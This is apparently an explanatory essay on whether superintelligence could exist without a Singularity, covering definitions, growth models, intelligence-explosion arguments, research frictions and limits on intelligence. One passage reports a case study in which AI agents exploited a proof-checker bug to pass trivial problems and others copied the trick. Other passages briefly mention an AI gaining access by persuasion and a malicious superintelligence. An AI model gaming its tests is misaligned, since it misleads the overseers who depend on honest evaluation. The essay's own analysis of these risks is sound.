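# Could superintelligence arrive without a Singularity?

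## What do "superintelligence", "Singularity" and "socially inert" mean?

A superintelligence is a mind, still hypothetical on most accounts, that is far more capable than any human. The technological Singularity is a hypothetical upheaval in which superintelligence changes human life so quickly and deeply that it cannot go on as before. The philosopher David Chalmers traces the shared history of the two ideas in *The Singularity* (2010). In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and an approaching singularity in history "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines than people can. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge linked the word "singularity" to such machines in the 1980s and 1990s, and the inventor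 Ray Kurzweil popularized it in 2005.

Perhaps because of this history, writers often treat the Singularity as following directly from superintelligence. Whether a superintelligence could exist without a Singularity depends partly on facts about technology and society, and partly on what the terms mean.

### Superintelligence

"Superintelligence" usually means an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", the definition in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject. A chess program does not qualify, however strong, because it excels in only one domain. The definition does not specify the intellect's goals, how many copies of it run or what it is connected to.

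Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind, set a harder test in *From AGI to ASI*. They reserve "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. The system must reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because people with unlimited tools could build a superintelligence and give it the problem, so no system would pass.

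The two definitions can disagree about a system that surpasses the best living specialist in every field by a wide margin but runs as a single copy at the pace of one person. By Bostrom's wording, it is a superintelligence. But it would very likely lose to 20,000 experts working for a decade (200,000 years of labour) on a task such as developing a new family of aircraft, and so would fail the DeepMind test. A million copies of it might pass, since Genewein and colleagues count a collective of millions of instances as one system. The choice of definition therefore affects how plausible an inert superintelligence looks. It is easier to imagine a lone genius changing little than a system that can outdo whole industries, although such a system might also never use that ability.

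Speed of thought is also different from quality of thought. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called a human-equivalent mind that merely runs very fast "weak superhumanity" and a mind that is better in kind "strong superhumanity". He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever reach a human insight. Chalmers also defines superintelligence by quality, as a mind at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

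None of these definitions makes a superintelligence all-powerful. Genewein and colleagues state that it would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they decline to assume that it could cure ageing or restore the climate. A reference page on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality, gives the example that a superintelligence cannot force a win at noughts and crosses against a human who plays correctly. But the page adds that writers who call a system superintelligent usually imply that it has all the properties of an advanced agent. An agent is a system that chooses its actions for the results it expects from them, and its goal is the result, or ranking of results, that it uses to choose. Bostrom's definition requires great ability but does not require any goal, so it leaves open whether a superintelligence would do anything unasked.

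### Singularity

In a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted discussions of the Singularity into three schools, which he called the intelligence explosion, the event horizon and accelerating change.

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, which could do the same in turn, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge includes this condition when quoting the passage, but Chalmers leaves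 it out. Researchers still dispute whether this self-improvement would keep accelerating or peter out.

Vinge defines the Singularity in terms of knowledge, as a point at which "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reported that science fiction writers, whose work is extrapolation, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", and he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also held that superhuman intelligence is the essence of the Singularity, and that technological progress without it would bring "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". A superhuman mind without an upheaval would count against his view. This could be tested by checking whether the old models still gave good forecasts after the mind appeared.

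Kurzweil (2005) popularized the use of "Singularity" to mean accelerating change in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. His Singularity is a future period in which technological change is so rapid and its effects so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He estimated that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. In this account, the Singularity results mainly from a trend that began long before superintelligence, which is one of the trend's products.

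Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* gives a longer list of nine meanings found in the literature and notes that many writers combine several. The last column below, which is not from his paper, shows how each meaning relates to superintelligence.

| Sandberg's heading | Meaning | Does superintelligence bring it about by definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and economy and society change with it | No |
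| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds the development of the next | No |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still, in a strong feedback loop | No: the loop has to run |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Smarter-than-human intelligence comes into being | Yes |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable | Only on the assumption that such a mind always has unpredictable effects |
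| Phase transition | Life shifts to a new form of organisation, for example from humans to artificial minds | No |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | No |
| Inflexion point | Growth along an S-shaped curve turns from speeding up to slowing down | No |
| Infinite progress | Progress in some domain becomes infinite in finite time | No, and few writers think it plausible |

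Sandberg attributes the fourth meaning to the Singularity Institute, a research group that defined the Singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". Under this definition, superintelligence cannot arrive without a Singularity, but that implies nothing about jobs, governments or lives. According to a reference page on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, people still use the term for anything from a period of rapid change to the mere creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

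In Good's sense, the connection between superintelligence and a Singularity is an empirical claim. Human engineers might reach superintelligence slowly, with no runaway loop. An intelligence explosion might also happen without changing the rest of society, because it requires "merely that a program self-improve to vastly outperform humans" (Muehlhauser 2012). Chalmers's argument also leaves the social consequences open. It goes from human-level AI to AI beyond the best human, and ends at superintelligence. He says separately that superintelligent outputs "will have a transformative impact on the rest of the world", but he says this to set aside doubts about machine consciousness and does not argue for it there.

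For the question of social effects, the most useful sense of "Singularity" is close to von Neumann's. In this sense, a Singularity is a change, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, so fast and deep that human affairs do not continue as before. Because this definition separates the intelligence from the change it causes, it allows that the intelligence might exist without the change.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

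In mathematics a singularity can be a point at which a quantity becomes infinite, and the borrowed word has misled people on both sides. Sandberg discusses a simple equation that shows what is at stake:

X′ = gX^φ

X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is the speed at which it grows, g is a constant, and the exponent φ (phi) expresses how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, knowledge grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If φ is greater than 1, the percentage rises as knowledge accumulates. This is hyperbolic growth, and in the formula knowledge becomes infinite at a definite date. If φ is between 0 and 1, knowledge grows by a smaller percentage each year. Each case in the table starts at 1, with an initial growth rate of 10 per cent a year.

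| Year | φ = ½ | φ = 1 (exponential) | φ = 2 (hyperbolic) | Growth rate in the hyperbolic case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 20% |
| 8 | 1.96 | 2.23 | 5.00 | 50% |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.00 | 100% |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100.00 | 1,000% |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | no finite value | none |

After two years the three curves differ by about 3 per cent, which is less than the error in most measures of technology or output. It is therefore hard to tell a coming explosion from a slowdown using only the early data.

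Some real quantities have followed a hyperbola for a while and then departed from it. Several researchers fitted world population to a curve of the form C/(T − t), which becomes infinite at the date T. The curve fit well until about 1970, when population growth began to fall short of it. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Sandberg reviews, found that a short series of exponentials described two million years of world output better than a hyperbola did. The exponentials had doubling times of 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. On that reading, the growth rate has jumped suddenly in the past, but output has not been heading toward infinity.

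Sandberg argues that the impossibility of infinite growth does not rule out a Singularity, because an infinity in a model usually marks the point where some other factor takes over, and a great deal can happen before that point. Kurzweil expects growth rates to stay finite but look vertical to unenhanced humans. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend growth curves into an S shape well before the infinite point, but say that nobody yet knows when those frictions would set in for AI research. Exponential growth could therefore be steep enough to overturn human affairs. It is also possible for machines' abilities to grow hyperbolically without wages, output or life expectancy doing the same.

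### Socially inert

A system is socially inert if, at any given date, society is much the same as it would have been without the system. Comparing society before and after the system arrives can mislead, because society changes anyway. It can also miss large effects. A superintelligence that quietly prevented a war would leave society looking the same as before, but it would not be inert, because the war would have happened without it.

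The world may change quickly even without the system. Genewein and colleagues consider what would happen if AI gained no new abilities and only became cheaper. If the cost of computing a fixed task falls to a quarter of its previous level every year, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They think it highly plausible that cheaper AI alone would bring large-scale automation. A superintelligence could therefore arrive during great social change and still be socially inert, if older, cheaper systems were causing the change.

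The verdict also depends on the period. After one year almost any invention looks inert, so ten years is a fairer first test and thirty a stricter one. Four measures cover most of what people mean by a changed society:

- Output: the total value of goods and services. Suppose that the world economy would have grown by 3 per cent a year without the system. Growth of 3.2 per cent would leave it about 2 per cent larger after ten years, which few people would notice. Growth of 10 per cent would leave it 93 per cent larger.
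- Power: who controls governments, armies and the largest firms.
- Deaths: how many people die, and whether the difference stands out from ordinary variation between years.
- Institutions: whether courts, elections, schools and money still work by rules that people would recognise.

A system has to pass on all four to be inert, so one that barely changed output but killed a million people would not qualify. The definition also covers the effects of the system's existence, not only of its actions, including people panicking, passing laws or abandoning careers because of it.

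### What has to hold for a superintelligence to change society

Between a powerful mind and a changed society lie several conditions, each of which could fail:

1. The system improves itself, or is powerful enough already when it arrives.
2. Its intelligence buys real results, such as cures, designs or victories that human effort would not have reached in the same time.
3. The economy takes those results up: firms build them, people buy them, and no slow step elsewhere cancels the gain.
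4. The system has a motive to act, or someone who has a motive uses it.
5. It has a channel to the world, whether a network connection, a robot, a bank account or a person who follows its advice.

There are reasons to expect most of these to hold. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that preceded the book, Bostrom (2009) writes that human brain power is arguably the chief factor limiting the development of civilisation. If that is right, more and better thinking should speed up that development a great deal. The channel between AI and the world has had less attention. Genewein and colleagues say that the form and scale of AI's interfaces to the world will matter greatly, as will legal constraints, but they leave both outside the scope of their forecast.

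If each of the five conditions had a 90 per cent chance of holding, and the chances were independent, there would be a 59 per cent chance of all five holding. But the chances are not independent. A system that is very good at getting results may also be good at finding channels, for instance by persuading people to give it access. Some routes to social change also don't require all five conditions. An attack with an engineered disease doesn't need the buyers and builders that economic transformation does.

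The chain can break in ways that produce three kinds of inert superintelligence. An unimpressive one is more intelligent than any human but achieves little more than people would have without it, either because they were not limited by a lack of intelligence or because the economy cannot use what it offers. An apathetic one could do a great deal but has no motive to, and nobody with a motive uses it. A malicious but ineffective one wants to do harm but lacks the means or is stopped by defences.

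Chalmers draws a similar distinction when he considers why intelligent systems might fail to create more intelligent ones. He reasons that someone who has a capacity will use it given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances, so the obstacles are either motivational or situational. If we extend this from building minds to changing society, a motivational obstacle gives the apathetic case and a situational obstacle gives the ineffective one, while the unimpressive system lacks the capacity itself. The unimpressive case would be the most stable, because a limit on what thought can achieve would apply to every superintelligence. An apathetic system can change society as soon as someone with a purpose directs it, and an ineffective one may need only a better connection to the world.

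## Would a superintelligence set off an intelligence explosion?

Good believed that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines than people can. Chalmers turned this remark into an argument with numbered premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise fails. Most of the dispute since then has been about how much each gain in intelligence helps produce the next one.

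### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers distinguishes AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average human, from AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, and AI++, his term for superintelligence. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+, so his argument doesn't depend on the sudden leap that some enthusiasts expect. He adds the condition "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest, that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

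Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so if people can copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, the copy will be an AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. In 2010 Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Genewein and colleagues now think it may come within a decade.

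The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it and the improved version yields more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not obviously extendible. Copying a brain may not be either, because making the copy more accurate would not make it more intelligent. Machine learning looks extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training.

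The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on Good's idea. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than themselves. If that machine can build a successor that exceeds it by at least as much, and each successor can do the same, the series eventually reaches superintelligence. This assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. But Chalmers allows that the gains might shrink from 10 per cent to 5, then to 2.5, and so on, in which case intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

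Chalmers replies that small differences in ability can have large effects. Turing was able to help design a computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This example is weak evidence, because Turing relied on mathematics and engineering from many other people. Chalmers also points out that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would produce some of the effects of an explosion. This reply holds even if the quality of thought levels off.

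Chalmers also considers whether the ability that amplifies itself is one that matters to society. Programming ability might explode while the ability to solve social problems, wage war or make peace does not. He answers that a superb designer without those abilities might still create systems that have them. He suspects that enough abilities are connected to make an explosion interesting, but calls the strength of the connections an open question. If they are weak, an explosion could transform computer science and leave most of human life unchanged.

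Chalmers thinks an explosion is most likely to fail for lack of motivation. Governments might forbid it, or an AI+ might realise that creating a more intelligent successor was against its own interests. A single AI+ that greatly valued creating better systems could overcome this, but if it was not the first AI+, others might stop it. Chalmers discussed a ban with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. They agreed that their government would not try to prevent AI+, because another country would then be more likely to build it first.

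### Superhuman machines without a runaway

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh (2016) expects superhuman machines but doubts that they will set off an intelligence explosion. He predicted that they were 30 or 40 years away, and suggested that people might have to program much of the machines' intelligence themselves, slowly and painfully.

Walsh argued that being able to do a task differs from being able to improve at it, and he considered this one of his strongest arguments. Chalmers thought that if machine learning produced an AI, people would probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm. Walsh replied that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but better speech recognition had done nothing to improve deep learning. Human researchers had made the improvements to deep learning. He saw the same pattern in people, who find it much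 easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general.

This example is now dated. Genewein and colleagues list ways AI already helps to develop AI, including automated searches for neural network designs and AI-assisted chip design. They also list AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to search for better programs. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices, an operation that takes up much of a neural network's computing time. AI's skill at its tasks therefore now helps to improve AI. But Walsh's distinction still matters, because a feedback loop can exist and be too weak to make progress accelerate.

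Walsh also asks why human intelligence should be a tipping point. Proponents answer that humans are the only animals clever enough to design new intelligence. Walsh objects that this assumes what they need to prove, namely that people can design a machine good enough to start an explosion. Even a superhuman machine might fall short of that level. The objection counts against the claim that an explosion is inevitable, but it doesn't show that the tipping point is far above human ability.

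Like Chalmers, Walsh considers gains that halve with each generation, so that a system could improve itself forever without doubling its original intelligence. He adds that the problems may get harder faster than the machines get better. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, called this the "complexity brake". He argued that the deeper people go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. Walsh does not estimate how strong this effect is, so his argument shows how an intelligence explosion could fail to happen, but not that this is likely.

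### The burden of proof

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes that intelligence would grow as fast as an explosion requires. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. In a model by Bostrom, it doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

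Thorstad thinks that, before considering the evidence, it is very unlikely that growth of this kind would continue while intelligence rose by several orders of magnitude. He therefore asks for strong evidence that it would, and doesn't think it's enough to show that such growth is physically possible. Past trends don't provide that evidence, because rapid growth often slows down, as world population growth did.

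He also points out that good ideas usually become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chipmakers' research fell by a factor of 18, so they needed far more staff and money to keep to Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years.

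In an intelligence explosion, each improvement would also increase research effort by providing better researchers or more of them. The explosion depends on this effort growing faster than the difficulty of the research.

### A model of returns to research

A simple growth model shows where the threshold lies. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed set of computers. Let R be all the research done on that software so far. The model relates the two by

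S = R^r

where r is the return to research. If r is 1, doubling the total amount of research doubles the software level. If r is 0.7, doubling the research raises the level by only 62 per cent.

Now suppose the software does all the research on itself. To double S, the total R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the software also works twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last.

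With r = 0.7, each doubling needs about 2.7 times as much research as the last. The software does that research twice as fast, so each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the one before. With r = 1.2, each doubling needs only about 1.8 times as much research and takes about 11 per cent less time, so infinitely many doublings would take about 9 times as long as the first. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

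| Software level compared with the start | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 32 times | 9.9 years | 5 years | 4.0 years |
| About 1,000 times | 54 years | 10 years | 6.3 years |
| About 1 million times | 1,097 years | 20 years | 8.3 years |
| Infinite | never | never | 9.2 years |

This model corresponds to φ = 2 − 1/r in the growth equation X′ = gX^φ, so growth is hyperbolic only when r is greater than 1.

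The model also shows that falling research productivity does not rule out an intelligence explosion. Each additional unit of research raises the software level by a percentage proportional to r/R. That percentage falls as R grows, whatever the value of r, so ideas get harder to find even when the model produces an explosion.

Thorstad's own example of computer chips illustrates this. Hardware capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose about 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. If the total stock of research grew in roughly the same proportion, r was about 5, far above the threshold. Even so, there was no explosion, because chips were not doing the research.

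But this calculation counts hardware capacity, and doubling that capacity may not double the ability to do research. Thorstad similarly objects to treating growth in hardware as growth in intelligence. On that view, doubling every two years for 50 years would have made machines 33 million times more intelligent, and he asks what "intelligence" could mean if that were true. According to a summary of his paper, he argues that 50 years of better hardware have brought diminishing gains in intelligence, whereas Bostrom assumes that AI gets rapidly easier to improve.

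### Estimates of the return

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that if AI automates AI research, feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would accelerate progress by improving algorithms and data, even without more hardware. Both this paper and Davidson's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues.

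Analysts estimate r by comparing the growth of research inputs with the growth of software performance. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* presents estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards) and language models. These estimates give considerable probability to values above 1, but their ranges fall on both sides of 1. The essay calls the available measures of inputs and outputs very imperfect.

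A small change in measurement can reverse the conclusion. Genewein and colleagues cite studies that found the computing needed for a given level of AI performance fell to a third each year, and a newer study of modern models that found it fell to a sixth. If the slower rate gives an r of 0.8, which implies that self-improvement slows down, then for the same growth in research the faster rate gives an r of 1.3, which implies an intelligence explosion.

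Past returns are also hard to apply to the future because human researchers had more and more computing power for their experiments during the years that supplied the data. If the number of artificial researchers grew but the number of chips did not, the researchers might spend much of their time waiting for results. Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms have historically made training and experiments more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. That would weaken the bottleneck, but would remove it only if the efficiency of experiments kept pace with the demand for them.

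In the follow-up, Davidson guesses that there is about a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. Either jump would be large but finite, because software has limits and r would fall as research approached them. Because r is so uncertain, there is little support for confidently predicting an explosion or ruling one out.

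### Faster is not always more intelligent

Some arguments for a Singularity depend on speed alone. Chalmers cites a version that Yudkowsky published in 1996. Suppose that computers double in speed after every two years of research, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research once they are as capable as people. The first doubling after that takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years.

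Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers who would notice an intelligence explosion by imagining a society of software minds in a virtual world. If extra computing power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, they notice no change, except that the world outside their computer appears to slow down. If the speed increases hyperbolically, an endless future for them fits into a finite time outside, without any of them becoming more intelligent.

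People outside the virtual world could at first record events in it and replay them slowly, but eventually their equipment would fall behind. The society would also have good reason to compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Hutter doubts that outside observers would still associate what they saw with intelligence. So an infinite increase in speed might not look like an intelligence explosion to anyone inside or outside the virtual world.

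Speeding up only the minds would be more useful because they could think for longer about each observation, but there may be a limit to what they can learn from a fixed amount of information. Extra computing power could instead support a larger population, which might make more inventions each year. Each member would be no more intelligent, though, and Hutter sees no clear evidence that larger groups make more intelligent decisions.

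The consequences for people outside depend on where the computing power comes from. In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes a better and better computer, which could leave society largely undisturbed. Once people could no longer communicate with the minds inside, they might watch the process as they would watch a black hole from a safe distance. In an outward explosion, more and more matter becomes computers, and people have to compete with superior minds for resources. But Hutter also expects competition among the software minds to favour those that seek more resources, which would push them to expand outward.

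His argument also shows why the scale of measurement matters. Suppose a chess program's strength is measured from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. If a researcher records 1/(1 − strength) instead, the score goes to infinity as the program approaches perfection, although its last improvements are tiny. Walsh makes the opposite point, that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A curve of "intelligence" is therefore hard to interpret unless its units correspond to something a system can do.

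### What could slow the loop

Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions that could slow progress from human-level AI to superintelligence, along with possible remedies.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Suitable training data runs out, and models that train naively on their own output can degenerate | Simulations, learning by interaction, and outputs that models improve with extra computing |
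| Resources | Investment, chips and energy cannot keep growing at the necessary rate | Income from AI, new infrastructure and greater efficiency |
| Current methods | Large neural networks trained in the present way may be insufficient | New methods, which AI may help researchers to find |
| Harder research | Each advance needs more effort or larger experiments | Large numbers of artificial researchers and better choices of experiment |
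| Abstraction | Systems that learn mainly from human concepts may be unable to form new ones | Learning from raw data and interaction, or larger groups of AI systems |
| Evaluation | Developers cannot measure general ability above the human level quickly and reliably | Automated tests and AI assistance for human evaluators |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public hostility lead governments to restrict development | Commercial and military competition |

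They leave the strength of each friction as an open research question, although they suggest that the increasing difficulty of research may be a minor friction. Training 18 times as many human chip researchers takes years. A company could start 18 times as many artificial researchers within hours if it had spare computing power, or within weeks if it had to install more. But this would multiply only the thinking, because the researchers would still have to run experiments, and nobody can speed up the manufacture of new chips without limit.

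The abstraction barrier could impose a similar delay. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern AI model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. If later systems need new concepts of this kind, they may have to test them against the physical world. Progress would then depend partly on how quickly experiments can be done.

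Evaluation is a particular problem for self-improvement because a system needs to know whether each change has made it better. If the test is faulty, the system may learn to exploit the fault. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which AI agents tried to prove difficult mathematical statements at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Some agents copied the trick, while others protested and tried to warn the organisers. In a self-improvement loop, faults like this could make test scores rise quickly while real ability stayed the same. The danger may also grow over time, because more capable systems are better at finding faults in their tests.

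People still take part in today's loops. AI systems help to write research code, analyse experiments and produce training data for later models. Genewein and colleagues also cite recent work outside AI research, including an AI system that converted a 500,000-line program into another programming language in less than two weeks. This work shows that AI can greatly speed up some tasks, but it is not enough to determine the value of r. If coding takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the team can work at most twice as fast unless its other tasks also speed up.

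Genewein and colleagues write that the automation of AI research has only just begun and has no historical precedent from which to forecast its course. They propose looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws" to predict from early data when self-improvement will level off. Researchers would have to distinguish very similar curves to do this. In the model above, the second doubling takes 16 months if r is 0.7 and 11 months if r is 1.2, and a change in the number of human researchers or chips could easily hide that difference.

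### Superintelligence by ordinary research

Even if r is below 1, people could build a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes, only one of which relies on recursive self-improvement. The others are larger models with more data and computing power, new kinds of algorithm, and large groups of cooperating AI systems. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, through better chips (1.5 times), more investment (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times).

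We can use the growth model to estimate what this outside effort could achieve. Suppose r is 0.7 and people add enough staff and computers to double the total stock of research every year. Software then improves by 62 per cent a year and reaches 1,000 times its original level in about 14 years. If the software instead improved only through its own research, and its first doubling took a year, it would need 54 years. Neither case involves an explosion. A thousandfold improvement might not amount to superintelligence, but software can still improve greatly when self-improvement is slow.

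Walsh thinks that if people have to build superhuman machines through ordinary research, the effect on the economy and society may be less dramatic than optimists or pessimists predict. He still expects AI to have a large impact on work and war. A gradual arrival would give people longer to prepare, but it would not limit what the finished system could do. A superintelligence that took 50 years to build could change society within a year of being finished. Even a superintelligence that emerged from an explosion in a few months could face problems that more intelligence does not solve.

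## Could a superintelligence be unimpressive because intelligence has limits?

A superintelligence would be unimpressive if its extra intelligence barely improved its results. This could happen if learning has a maximum efficiency that people have nearly reached, if much of what people would like to predict or control depends on chance, or if science is limited more by missing facts than by poor reasoning. These limits would affect different tasks, and results from 2026 on forecasting and persuasion provide a partial test.

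### A limit on learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) called for a definition of intelligence that would allow comparisons between machines and between machines and people. He also introduced a test in that paper, and ARC Prize's web page about the test, *ARC-AGI*, gives his definition as how efficiently a system acquires skills on unknown tasks. By this measure, a player who masters a new game in ten rounds is more intelligent than one who needs 10,000 rounds to play equally well.

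In March 2026, Chollet argued that this kind of intelligence has an upper bound because it is a conversion ratio, the rate at which experience turns into skill. He compared increasing it to "making the ball rounder", where each improvement matters less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. If no learner could master a certain task from fewer than ten examples, someone who needs 12 could reduce that number by only two, however intelligent they became. Chollet accepted that individuals fall somewhat short of the bound and that machines would be faster and have better memory, but he thought people could get most of those advantages from external tools.

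Towell replies in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that the bound depends on the kind of problem. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no single method is best across all possible problems. Human minds evolved to handle problems with a moderate number of parts, so they may be close to ideal for those and poor at others. The theorem supports this less than it seems to, because it covers every logically possible problem, including those with no pattern. Towell's objection needs examples of important problems that people handle badly.

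Towell gives protein folding as an example. A protein's shape depends on how thousands of its parts interact at once, and researchers with supercomputers failed for decades to predict it reliably. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, says that human methods levelled off at about 40 per cent accuracy, while Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program reached about 90 per cent. Towell attributes the difference to working memory, which holds about seven items in people. A person can write 500 variables in a notebook but can still think about only a few at a time. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three variables from 500, and checking them all at one combination per second would take 240 days without a break.

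AlphaFold does not refute Chollet, though. People designed it, so he could count it as one of their tools. It also learned from a large collection of protein structures that experimenters had worked out, not from little experience. But it does show that a mind at the bound on learning efficiency could still gain a great deal from other abilities.

Nobody knows how close people are to the bound. Towell identifies the theoretical optimum as Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. No real computer can run it, so there is no perfect learner to compare people with. The writer Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, argued that physical quantities are finite, so intelligence probably is too, and asked what evidence there is that people are not already at the maximum. But a finite limit can still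 be very far away, as the speed of light is from the speed of a racehorse, which is about 15 million times slower.

### What chance puts out of reach

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect relatively few real-world mental tasks to be like chess, where AI far outperforms people. Many other tasks, they think, have a high irreducible error, which comes from chance and can't be removed by any amount of intelligence. They believe people already perform near that limit.

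A biased coin shows what this means. Suppose everyone knows that a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time. We can score each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability of heads and the result, which counts as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the average score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the forecaster's own error and the second is the irreducible error.

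| Forecast of heads | Forecaster's error | Irreducible error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

A superintelligence that knew only the coin's bias would score 0.21, the same as a child who had learned to answer "70 per cent". If it could film each toss with a very fast camera, it might calculate how the coin would land and do much better. The irreducible error therefore depends on what information a forecaster can get.

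In a chaotic system, the present may fully determine the future, but small errors in measuring the present grow until the forecast is useless. Weather forecasts become random after about 15 days, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Suppose the error doubles every two days. Halving the initial error then adds two days to the useful forecast. Making the measurements a million times more accurate, which takes about 20 halvings, adds only 40 days. Extending the forecast from 15 days to a year would require measurements about 10⁵² times more accurate. A more intelligent forecaster could make better use of the existing measurements, but could not get that precision by reasoning.

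It is sometimes possible to control a system despite limits on predicting it. A pilot can't predict each gust of wind a minute ahead, but can correct for it when it comes. If a machine measured and responded faster than people do, it could control some systems that neither it nor people could predict.

Small gains near the limit can also be valuable in a competition. Suppose a coin lands heads 52 per cent of the time while other people offer even odds. Changing a forecast from 50 per cent to the correct 52 improves its average score by only 0.0004. But a gambler who staked 4 per cent of their current money on heads in each of 1,000 tosses would typically turn £100 into about £220. That money comes from other gamblers, so a superintelligence with a slight edge might become rich without making society any richer. It would then fail the test of inertness by gaining power before it had raised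 output.

### Forecasting world events

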